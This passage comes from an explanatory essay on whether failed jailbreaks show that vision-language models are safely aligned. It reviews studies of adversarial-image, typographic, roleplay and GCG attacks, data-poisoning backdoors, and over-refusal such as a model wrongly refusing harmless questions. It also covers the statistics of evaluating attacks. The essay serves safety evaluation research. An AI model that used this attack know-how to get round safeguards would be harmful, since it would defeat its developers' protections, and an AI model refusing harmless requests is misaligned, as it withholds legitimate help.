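# Do failed attacks show that frontier vision-language models are safely aligned?

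## The claim and what it would take to be true

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can photograph a rash or a page of a contract and ask about it. Developers train these models to decline requests for help with serious harm. Researchers test that training with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help its developers meant it to withhold. If jailbreaks that used to work stop working, whether we can conclude that the model has become safe depends on what "safe" means and on what else could have stopped the attacks.

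### From image to text

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. Pixels aren't in the model's vocabulary, so a VLM needs another way to turn a picture into embeddings. It usually consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

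*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model LLaVA, used about the simplest connector possible, a single matrix W. The vision encoder, already trained on images, divides the picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Multiplying these lists, Z, by W gives H = WZ, a set of vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. If the encoder produces 1,024 numbers per patch and each word embedding has 4,096, then W has 4,096 by 1,024 entries, which are learned in training. The language model takes in H along with the embeddings of the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time.

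Newer models keep this outline but add to it. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in that family of open models is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, so a 32-by-32 grid of features becomes 256 tokens. The model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Training starts with the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. All three parts then train together on roughly two trillion more tokens of mixed image and text data. In some recent designs, the separate connector shrinks or disappears. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports this for natively multimodal models, which learn from images and text in a single network from the start.

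The form in which a picture reaches the language model matters for safety. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing Qwen3-VL's predecessor, explains that the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. But a patch vector need not match the embedding of any word. The typed word "knife", a picture of that word and a photograph of a knife reach the language model as three different sets of numbers, and only training makes the model treat them alike.

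### How developers train a model to decline

Safety training here means training meant to make the model itself decline harmful requests or limit its responses to what is safe. It mostly happens late, in a stage called post-training, and relies on a few methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests with a response for each and trains the model to make those responses more probable. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two responses to the same request, and the developer trains the model to favor the kind they chose. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and the developer rewards the good ones.

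For years, refusal was considered the good response to a harmful request, but training a model to refuse can make its response depend on how the request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and flatly refused the more suspicious-sounding one. Its training had taught it to sort requests by apparent intent, which the change in wording altered.

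Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is to judge the response instead of the request. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a safe partial answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers a constructive alternative. In the reinforcement stage, each response gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r = h × s*. To illustrate with invented scores, complete dangerous instructions might get *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. An explanation of the general principle that also points to licensed professionals might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards this third response.

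Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on safe partial answers did better on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally well on openly malicious ones. OpenAI ran and graded this comparison itself. The move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives extends beyond OpenAI to post-training research more widely, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026).

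The change makes testing harder. When refusal was the only correct response to a harmful request, a tester could learn a fair amount by counting refusals. Now a model can discuss the subject of a harmful request at some length and still behave as its developers intended, so someone has to decide where acceptable general information ends and real help begins.

### Why training on text may not reach images

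All of these methods rely on examples, so how the model responds to inputs unlike those examples depends on how its training generalises. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) uses a term from earlier work, "mismatched generalization", for cases where a model's abilities generalise further than its safety training. A model may learn to interpret photographs, diagrams and handwriting from trillions of tokens, while most of the examples that taught it to refuse requests were typed sentences.

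The most direct test of this is a few years old and used small models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, started with a VLM on which 95.4% of harmful image-and-text requests and 64.7% of harmful text-only requests succeeded. Preference training on text-only safety data lowered the text-only rate to 40.9% but the image-and-text rate only to 90.8%. Preference training on image-and-text data lowered the image-and-text rate to 14.0%. The two datasets differed in more than the presence of images, but those other differences alone can't easily explain why text-only training lowered the text-only rate by about 24 points and the image-and-text rate by only about 5.

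They also found that teaching a language model to handle images can damage its safety training. After this adaptation, harmful text requests succeeded against Llama 2 Chat 54.4% of the time, up from 10.4%, even though the researchers had filtered unsafe material out of the training data.

More recent models do much better overall, but the unevenness persists. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open VLMs, four of them natively multimodal. In one comparison, they kept the typed question neutral and put the harmful content in the image, either as a picture of something harmful or as a written request. All ten models refused the written requests more often. The gap ran from 6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B (89.2% refusals for pictures, 95.1% for writing) to 51 points for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (10.4% and 61.7%). The test material may explain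 some of the gap, since a picture usually conveys an intention less exactly than a sentence. The study also relied on a single model to classify responses as refusals.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar split in a pilot experiment, where 98.3% of responses were safe when the text carried the harmful cue and 53.3% were safe when the image carried it. They then examined 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the response showed no sign that the model had noticed the risky thing in the image. The other 63% addressed the risky thing, sometimes by name, but raised no safety concern about it. Better image recognition would not fix that second group, because the model recognised the risky thing but did not treat it as a reason to decline.

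One suspected cause is the distance between a model's image and text embeddings. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models respond unsafely more often when this distance is larger, and that reducing it during pretraining improved safety without any safety data. All these measurements come from open models with at most about 32 billion parameters. Developers of the large closed models may use far more image-based safety data, so the figures are a reason to check those models but should not be used to estimate how they behave.

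### What the claim says

The claim that a frontier VLM is safely aligned, put precisely enough to test, has three parts.

1. The model declines harmful requests or safely limits its answer, whether the harm lies in the text, in the image or only in the two together.
2. The model helps with harmless requests, including those that look a little like harmful ones.
3. The model keeps doing both when someone designs inputs to make it stop.

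The third part is what makes the alignment robust, and it means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. For example, the attacker might have an ordinary account, see only the model's answers, be able to upload any image and try up to a thousand times. A claim made under that threat model doesn't cover someone who has a copy of the model's weights.

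The third part of the claim is about every attack that the threat model allows, but the evidence for it always comes from a finite list of attacks that somebody actually ran. The usual argument therefore goes from "every attack we tried failed" to "every attack the threat model allows would fail". One successful attack is enough to refute that conclusion, or at least weaken it, but no number of failed attacks establishes it unless something connects the attacks that were run with the rest of those allowed.

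Failed attacks support the claim that a model is safely aligned only if we assume, roughly, that testers would probably have found an attack that works if one existed. Whether that assumption is believable depends on attack coverage and attack power. Attack coverage is how much of the space of possible attacks the evaluation has tried. Attack power is the probability that an attack finds a weakness when one exists, and testers can measure it only on models whose weaknesses are already known. A run of failures is good evidence for the claim when coverage and power are both high, but when power is low, the attacks would be expected to fail whether or not the model had weaknesses.

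In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several frontier VLMs on existing collections of jailbreaks and found GPT-5.2 "strong and balanced". They left out query-based attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the input to the model's responses, because these were too slow and unstable to run. From GPT-5.2's scores, they thought it reasonable to expect strong safety under those attacks too, which is an inference from one kind of attack to another. They do not claim that GPT-5.2 resists every attack, since they also wrote that none of the models they tested was completely robust.

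The claim is also ambiguous about the range of requests an attack must work on. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. A model with no universal jailbreak may still comply with harmful requests when a separate attack is made for each one. "Nobody has found a universal jailbreak" is therefore a weaker statement than the third part of the claim.

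### Attacks and scores

Some general terms describe how the attacks that Ma and colleagues ran differ from those they left out. A heuristic attack follows a hand-designed pattern that does not change with the target's responses. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises for the particular target and its defences. A transfer attack is developed on one model and then tried on another. It can begin as either kind, but it no longer adapts if the tester replays it unchanged. Attackers also differ in access. White-box access includes the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, while black-box access covers only the outputs.

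The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful requests that a scorer counts as answered. Suppose a tester turns each of 200 harmful requests into an image by the same fixed pattern and sends each image to a VLM once. A judge model marks 6 of the 200 responses as giving the harmful help. The attack success rate is 3%, which the tester may prefer to report as a safe rate of 97%. A second tester tries the same requests on the same model, but after each refusal revises the image based on the response, up to twenty times. Now 70 requests succeed, or 35%. Both results are valid, but the 3% applies only to one fixed pattern, and only the second test measures how the model responds to an attacker who persists.

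If all one has is the first tester's 3%, several explanations are open:

- Robust training: the model has learned to recognise harmful requests in whatever form they arrive, which is the explanation the claim needs.
- Weak attacks: the model has exploitable weaknesses, but these attacks had little chance of finding them.
- Training on the very attacks tested: the developer put these patterns, or close relatives of them, into the safety training, and the model learned the patterns without learning what makes the requests harmful.
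- Failure to understand the image: the model could not make out the request and so had nothing harmful to answer.
- External filters: a separate classifier around the model blocked the input or the output, and the score belongs partly to the classifier.
- General caution: the model declines a great deal of anything unusual, harmless requests included, a fault known as over-refusal.
- Scoring errors: the scorer marked harmful answers as safe.

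Any mixture of these is possible, and a low attack success rate alone does not distinguish them. In Lee and colleagues' tests of small models, attacks on a model given one kind of safety training succeeded 0.0% and 0.4% of the time on two image benchmarks, but 39.5% of the time on a third, where the harm comes from combining innocent-looking text with an innocent-looking picture. Attacks on another version of the same model succeeded an average of 0.7% of the time across all three benchmarks, but that version also refused 73.2% of a set of harmless questions.

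## What a failed attack can show

A low attack success rate can result from robust training or from weak attacks. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to state this problem clearly for language models, and it also described a way to check whether the attacks were too weak.

"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" tests whether a model trained to be helpful and harmless stays harmless when someone searches for the worst possible input. It uses two published attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which use white-box access to search automatically for a string of tokens that leads a model to a chosen output. The attacker can add up to 30 tokens to the user's side of a chat, before or after the user's question. An attack succeeds if the reply contains a particular toxic word or phrase.

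The three targets were GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna. GPT-2, an early model, had no chat or safety training, and LLaMA had no safety training. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA that its developers fine-tuned to avoid toxic and otherwise harmful output.

| Model | ARCA, tokens after the question | ARCA, tokens before it | GBDA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84% | 67% | 16% | 12% |
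| LLaMA | 61% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, but safety training may not be the reason. LLaMA had no safety training, yet moving the added tokens from after the question to before it cut ARCA's success rate on LLaMA from 61% to 2%, slightly lower than on Vicuna with the tokens in the same position.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that the attacks on Vicuna failed either because the model was robust or because the attacks were too weak to distinguish a robust model from a vulnerable one.

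### Cases with a known answer

Choosing between these explanations required test cases in which a successful input certainly existed. If an attack fails on such a case, the attack must be at fault. With text, these cases can be built by brute force, because a short string of tokens has a limited number of possible values and a computer can try many of them.

They began with snippets of text from Wikipedia. They put short token sequences in front of each snippet, one at a time, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. They tried every possible sequence when there were few enough, and a random million otherwise. Many snippets were unsuitable. "How are you doing?" has thousands of plausible continuations, depending on the context. But after "Barack" the model almost always continues with "Obama", whatever comes before. An exception is when the text in front is "The first name [", which makes the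 model likely to close the bracket instead.

The researchers used rare exceptions of this kind as test cases. They chose continuations that came up about once in a million and tested whether each attack could find text that produced them. Any text that worked counted, and the brute-force search had already proved that at least one existed. The target words were harmless, since the test measures only whether an attack can make the model give an output known to be possible.

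ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Carlini and colleagues then made the task easier by letting the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed. ARCA solved 14.6% with twice as many tokens, 25.8% with five times as many, and 30.6% with ten times as many. GBDA solved only 9.5% with ten times as many.

The attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist in GPT-2, and the researchers thought the attacks were unlikely to do better on aligned models, which are harder to attack. So the low scores on Vicuna were not evidence that its safety training had stopped the attacks, or that the model was vulnerable.

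### Where the test came from

The method goes back to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). They worked on image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool by changing an image very slightly. Researchers had published hundreds of defences against this, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted a way to spot an unreliable evaluation without first breaking the defence.

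Their test turns the defended classifier into one that is certainly vulnerable. For a given image, the tester makes one set of copies with small changes and another with the largest change that the threat model allows. The tester keeps every layer of the classifier except the last and trains a new last layer to tell the two sets apart perfectly. The original image belongs with the slightly changed copies, so every copy in the other set is an allowed version of the image that the modified classifier labels differently. The tester then runs the original attack on the modified classifier and counts how often it finds such a version.

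Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which stronger attacks could break. The original evaluations of 11 fell short of the 95% pass mark. In one case, the attack found a planted weakness only 4% of the time. The researchers traced this to an error in the evaluation's code. After they corrected the error and ran the attack for longer, it found a planted weakness every time, and the defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. In another case, the original attack had ignored the defence's detector. An attack adapted to the detector cut accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

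Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked but the researchers had aimed it at the wrong labels, a mistake the test cannot catch. In the other, the planted weaknesses were so easy to find that random guessing found them more than 75% of the time. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting an attack. An adequate attack may also fail the test if the planted weaknesses are much harder to find than real ones.

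That second error is a fair objection to the 11.1% figure. ARCA got the same GPT-2 to produce toxic words 67% to 84% of the time, so it can work on that model, but it did badly at finding outputs that occur once in a million. The rarer a frontier model's remaining weaknesses are, the more attacking it resembles the search for rare outputs. Safety training presumably removes the common weaknesses first, which would make that search the better guide, but this is a guess.

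Carlini and colleagues took the brute-force part of their method from *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Lucas and colleagues searched for weaknesses around an image by testing points on a regular grid in a small slice of the space of possible changes. They then checked whether a standard gradient-based attack could find weaknesses for the same images in the same slice.

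On an undefended classifier, one run of the attack found 92% of the images that any of the methods tested showed to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On a classifier with a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, one run found only 63%, while the grid still found 95%. The defence left the weaknesses in place but made them harder to find by following gradients.

If an attack that broke last year's model fails on this year's, the developer may have removed the weaknesses or may only have moved them out of that attack's reach. We cannot tell which from the attack's earlier success rate.

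### Images, and a conjecture about text

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images, again with white-box access, by adjusting the pixels of an image until the model gave the chosen toxic output. The attack success rate was 100% on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, all open VLMs of the time. The changes were small, and LLaVA needed the smallest, with an average distortion of 0.86 compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the others.

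Images are easier to attack than text because an attacker can make many tiny changes to pixel brightness, following the gradient towards the output they want. With text, they have to replace one whole token with another, and the gradient is a much poorer guide to how that will change the output.

Text attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, but images could make Mini GPT-4, which was built on Vicuna, produce any output the attackers chose. Mini GPT-4's developers had left Vicuna's weights frozen when they connected it to a vision encoder, so Vicuna was already capable of producing harmful output when the text attacks failed.

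Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might bring out the same behavior. They were right to go no further than a conjecture, because image vectors need not match any word's embedding. An image attack that works therefore does not prove that some text attack would.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) answered this question the same year in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They tested several text attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, including GBDA, the weaker of the two attacks in the GPT-2 test. Each attack had to make the model output an exact harmful string. GBDA scored 0% on both models, while a new attack called GCG scored 88% on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2 Chat. They also searched for a single piece of text that would work across many harmful requests. On requests not used in the search, GCG's text succeeded 98% of the time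 on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2 Chat, compared with 6% and 0% for GBDA's.

A tester who had only GBDA would have correctly reported an attack success rate of zero for Llama 2 Chat, but a better attack succeeded against the same weights.

GCG has since become a standard test, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it also succeeds against GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open model. But GCG's power is in doubt. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) compared it with a search without gradients, using the same starting point and the same number of steps and candidates for both, and found no significant advantage for GCG. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a version of GCG guided by random numbers did about as well as the real one on a Qwen model, and sometimes better.

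Both comparisons concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf, so they may not carry over fully to jailbreaks. If they do, GCG is closer to broad trial and error than we would expect from its design. Trial and error works well only when weaknesses are common, so we should be careful about reading much into GCG's failure on a heavily trained model.

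### Known weaknesses in vision-language models

No one seems to have published the equivalent test for VLMs, in which a tester plants a weakness that an image can trigger and then checks whether the attacks in an evaluation find it. The closest work is *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour the developer did not intend. The researchers planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 by tampering with up to 5% of the fine-tuning data. The triggers were text, images or a combination of the two, and one of the planted behaviours was compliance with harmful requests. The benchmark measures whether a backdoor works for someone who knows the trigger. Giving the same models to testers who do not know the trigger would measure attack power.

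Outside VLMs, *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test with some of the same logic. GPT-Red is a model trained to attack other models. Its developers took test environments for which human red-teamers had written attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write its own. If a human attack is known to work in an environment, GPT-Red's failure there is evidence that GPT-Red is a weak attacker, not that the target is safe. The paper acknowledges that people may still find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

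An easier check doesn't require planting a weakness. If one attack exposes a weakness in a model, we can see how the other attacks in the same evaluation did against that model. For this we can use *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), which reports refusal rates for ten VLMs, all now old, under five fixed attacks. The table below shows six of the models and three of the attacks.

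| Model | Refusals under Visual Roleplay | Refusals under FigStep | Refusals under Visual Adversarial Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-V | 2.5% | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 2.5% | 30.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 96.5% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 29.5% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

A tester who ran only the attack in the last column would have found that all ten models refused at least 92.5% of the time, and might have called all of them safe. Visual Roleplay brought four of the ten below 30%. For those four, we know that a weakness existed and that the attack in the last column mostly missed it. (A response that is not a refusal is not always harmful, so the weakness may be smaller than the refusal rates suggest.)

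The last column also shows that an attack's power depends on how it is used and which model it targets. Visual adversarial examples are optimised images, the same class of attack that scored 100% for Carlini and colleagues. However, they made their images for the models they were attacking, and such images often fail on other models.

The comparison is much less informative for Claude-3.5-sonnet. The model refused at least 99.5% of the time under all five attacks, so there was no known weakness that an attack could have missed. The model may have been robust, or all five attacks may have been too weak. The same uncertainty applies to most frontier models today, so it would be useful to plant a weakness on purpose.

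### How far a failure should move us

If we know an attack's power, we can calculate how much its failure is worth. Suppose that a model is either robust, in which case the attack certainly fails, or vulnerable, in which case the attack succeeds with probability *w*, its power. The chance that it fails on a vulnerable model is then 1 − *w*. By Bayes' rule, one failure changes the odds that the model is robust as follows:

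new odds = old odds × 1 / (1 − *w*)

For someone who starts with even odds that a model is robust, one failure of an attack with a power of 11.1%, like ARCA in the GPT-2 test, multiplies the odds by 1/0.889, or about 1.125. The probability that the model is robust rises from 50% to about 53%. If the power is 90%, the odds become ten to one and the probability rises to about 91%.

Evidence from failed weak attacks can add up if the attacks are independent, meaning that one attack's failure on a vulnerable model doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Ten such failures, each of an attack with 11.1% power, multiply the odds that the model is not vulnerable by 1/0.889¹⁰, or about 3.2, which raises the probability from 50% to about 76%. Twenty provide about as much evidence as one failure of the attack with 90% power.

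The 11.1% figure is only an illustration. It describes one text attack on GPT-2 and a particular kind of rare target, and there is no comparable figure for attacks on frontier VLMs. An evaluation that reports only failures gives no value for *w*, so readers have to assume one, usually without noticing.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Attacks in a published collection often resemble each other, because researchers build on one another's work and developers train against the results. If ten attacks all miss the same weaknesses, then once the first has failed, the other nine will fail too, and the probability stays at 53%. Ten failures are only slightly more informative if the attacks miss most of the same weaknesses.

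A less extreme case is probably more realistic. Suppose that none of the ten attacks can find the weaknesses in half of all vulnerable models, and that each attack has an independent 22.2% chance of succeeding on the other half, so the average power is still 11.1%. After ten failures, the probability that the model is not vulnerable is about 65%. A thousand more failed attacks of the same family could not raise it above 67%, because they would all fail on half of the vulnerable models anyway, so raising it further would require a different kind of attack.

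For the same reason, the failures from running one attack on 200 harmful requests are not independent. If the model has learned to recognise that attack's pattern, the attack will fail on all 200.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that we should presume a defence is not robust until its evaluation shows otherwise, and the record of broken defences supports them. The table repeats the calculation with a starting probability of 10%.

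| Evidence | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, power 3.1% | 51% | 10% |
| One failure, power 11.1% | 53% | 11% |
| One failure, power 30.6% | 59% | 14% |
| One failure, power 90% | 91% | 53% |
| Ten independent failures, power 11.1% | 76% | 26% |
| Ten failures, half of vulnerable models out of reach | 65% | 17% |
| Ten failures, one shared blind spot | 53% | 11% |

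For the sceptic in the last column, even the failure of a very good attack leaves the question close to a coin toss.

The calculation so far assumes that a robust model never gives a harmful answer, which is a stricter standard than most people need. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a more general version that compares a model of elevated risk with one of acceptable risk. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test procedure produces a harmful answer from the elevated-risk model, and *q*₀ the chance for the acceptable-risk model. A single failed attack multiplies the odds that the tested model has elevated risk by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

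If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one failure cuts the odds of elevated risk to a ninth of their previous value. If *q*₀ is instead 0.85, it cuts them only to two-thirds, and if *q*₀ is also 0.9, the odds do not change. *q*₀ can be high because, for example, the scorer marks harmless answers as harmful. An attack is therefore a good test only if it succeeds often on vulnerable models and rarely on acceptable ones.

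### No successes in 1,680 attempts

Some evaluations seem to avoid these problems by relying on numbers. Suppose testers make 1,680 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance *p* of success, the chance of no successes would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁸⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/1680), so we can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.18%. For a large number of attempts *n* with no successes, this bound is approximately 3/*n*. Kaur credits this kind of bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

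A run of clean prompts can be strong evidence against fairly common failures, and it needs no estimate of attack power. Kaur calculates that 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds of a 1% harm rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, by a factor of ten. The evidence weakens quickly as harm gets rarer. A clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds of a 0.1% rate, relative to a 0.05% rate, by only 23%.

A bound of 0.18% can also allow a good deal of harm. A service that received a million requests like the ones in the test could give nearly 1,800 harmful answers and still be within the bound.

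The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 1,680 attempts were 168 harmful requests, each placed in ten similar images. If the model treats all ten versions of a request alike, the testers effectively have 168 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 1.8%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as those in the test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain that an attack success rate estimates a quantity whose definition must include a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests and a threat model. If any of these changes, so does the quantity, and the old bound no longer applies.

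An attacker looks for any input that works, however unusual, and may need only one, so they have no reason to draw inputs from the tester's distribution. The continuations in the GPT-2 test came up about once in a million random contexts. A tester who tried 1,680 random contexts would have had about a 0.17% chance of finding one, and would almost certainly have reported a clean result. They would have needed about three million contexts for a 95% chance. Because ARCA searches for a solution instead of sampling at random, it found one in 11.1% of cases, even though it was a poor attack by the standard of that test.

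## What a low attack success rate actually counts

A failed attack on a VLM may be a refusal (or a safe partial answer), a misreading of the image, an irrelevant answer, such as a description of the image's layout, or a block by an external filter. Only a refusal is evidence about safety training, so testers have to sort the failures by type before interpreting the attack success rate.

Suppose a tester makes the same 1,000 attempts on three models and gets harmful help 40 times from each. All three have an attack success rate of 4%, but the types of failure among the other 960 attempts differ greatly from model to model.

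| Outcome | Careful model | Poor reader | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Refusal by the model | 900 | 160 | 60 |
| Misread image | 30 | 700 | 50 |
| Irrelevant answer | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Block by an external filter | 10 | 40 | 820 |
| Refusals, counting only refusals and harmful help | 900 of 940 (96%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The last row leaves out misreadings, irrelevant answers and filter blocks. In the remaining attempts, where only the model's own training could prevent harmful help, the filtered model gave it 40% of the time. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for the excluded attempts, because the images a model misreads may differ in other ways from those it reads correctly. But they reflect safety training much more closely than the 4% does.

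### Sorting real failures

Many studies search responses for stock refusal phrases and count every other response as a successful attack. Their attack success rate is therefore 1 minus the refusal rate, with no breakdown of the failures. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) proposed scoring responses in two stages instead.

In the first stage, a judge model classifies each response as a refusal, a harmful answer, or a response that neither refuses nor follows the instruction. Partial refusals, which give some of what the user asked for and withhold the rest, count as refusals. In the second stage, the judge grades each harmful answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and helpful it is, and the researchers rescale the grade to run from 0 to 1. The judge, a small OpenAI model, scores each response three times, and the researchers use the majority result.

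Ren and colleagues tested four open VLMs on four collections of attacks. These covered optimised pixel changes, harmful requests written into images, requests split between text and image, and text and images that look harmless separately but are harmful together. The table gives the totals, and its last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Refused | Did not follow the instruction | Gave harmful help | Refusals, counting only refusals and harmful help |
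|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20% | 76% | 4% | 83% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 15% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 39% | 1% | 59% | 40% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 42% | 1% | 57% | 42% |

Llama 3.2 Vision has an attack success rate of 4% under this scheme. Its rate would be 80% under the older scheme, because only 20% of its responses were refusals.

Ren and colleagues trace much of Llama's 76% to a fault in the model. It often mistook a request for a question about someone's identity and said it couldn't provide that, even when asked only what text an image contained. The judge was instructed to label a response as non-following rather than refusal if it showed signs of both, so the 76% probably includes these mistaken refusals. They aren't evidence that the model recognises harm. The fault also affects harmless questions, and the refusals may disappear once the developer fixes it.

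Among the responses that addressed the request, Llama still refused far more often than the other three models. But partial refusals account for 6 of the 20 percentage points counted as Llama's refusals. If those count as successes for the attacker, its refusal rate in the last column falls from 83% to 58%.

The success rate leaves out how severe each harmful answer was. Llama's harmful answers had average severity grades between 0.49 and 0.70 across the four collections, and Qwen's between 0.70 and 0.86, so Llama's few harmful answers were also less helpful to an attacker. All four models are now old, so the figures are useful mainly for showing how much the sorting can change a result.

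### When the model cannot read the request

*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (Zhou, Peng et al., 2025) expresses the chance that an attack succeeds as the product of three probabilities: that the model understands the harmful request, that it doesn't refuse a request it has understood, and that the resulting answer is harmful and on target. Suppose the third probability is 1. A model that understands 80% of requests and refuses 95% of those has an attack success rate of 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. A model that understands 5% of requests and refuses 20% of those has a rate of 0.05 × 0.8, also 4%.

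An experiment at Cisco shows how much a model's ability to read the text in an image can affect the attack success rate. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested 1,000 adversarial prompts, presenting each as typed text and as images of that text in twelve font sizes.

| Model | Success with barely legible images | Success with readable images | Success with typed text |
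|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 6–8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 16–22% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0% | 73–76% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 41–48% | 48.9% |

A tester who used only the smallest text could have reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe 98.8% of the time. The same prompts succeeded about one time in five when the text was large enough to read. Only the text size had changed, so most of the apparent safety came from poor legibility. Heavy blur had a similar effect, cutting the attack success rate on Claude from 18.0% to 0.7%.

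The gap between readable images and typed text is harder to interpret. Nearly a quarter of the prompts contained machine-made strings whose exact characters matter, so small reading errors could spoil them. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images. But prompts in ordinary language also succeeded less often as images on GPT-4o and Claude, so reading errors are probably not the whole explanation.

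A model that is safe because it can't read may become less safe as its vision improves. Suppose the poor reader in the invented example learns to understand all 700 images it used to misread. If it still refuses 80% of the requests it understands, it will give harmful help 140 more times, and its attack success rate will rise from 4% to 18%, even though its safety training is no worse than before.

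Text jailbreaks offer a parallel. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, applied jailbreaks to science questions and measured how well Claude models still answered them. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the question in a code. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, often failed because it couldn't decode the question, while the more capable Opus 4.5 could decode several of the codes that Haiku couldn't.

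Being better at reading text in images doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, though. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, a 2025 paper on instructions hidden in images, found that smaller models could copy out such instructions accurately but were less vulnerable to them. Such an attack needs a model that can read the instructions, but a model that can read them may not follow them.

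A tester can check for misreading by asking the model to copy out the text in the same images. When Ren and colleagues did this, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5 copied it correctly, so misreading is unlikely to explain many of the failed attempts against them. But a model that fails the copying test may still understand enough to do harm. LLaVA couldn't copy out the words, yet it gave harmful help in 48% of attempts with requests written into images. The researchers found that the words closest to LLaVA's internal representation of one such image included "illegal" and "method".

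### Filters around the model

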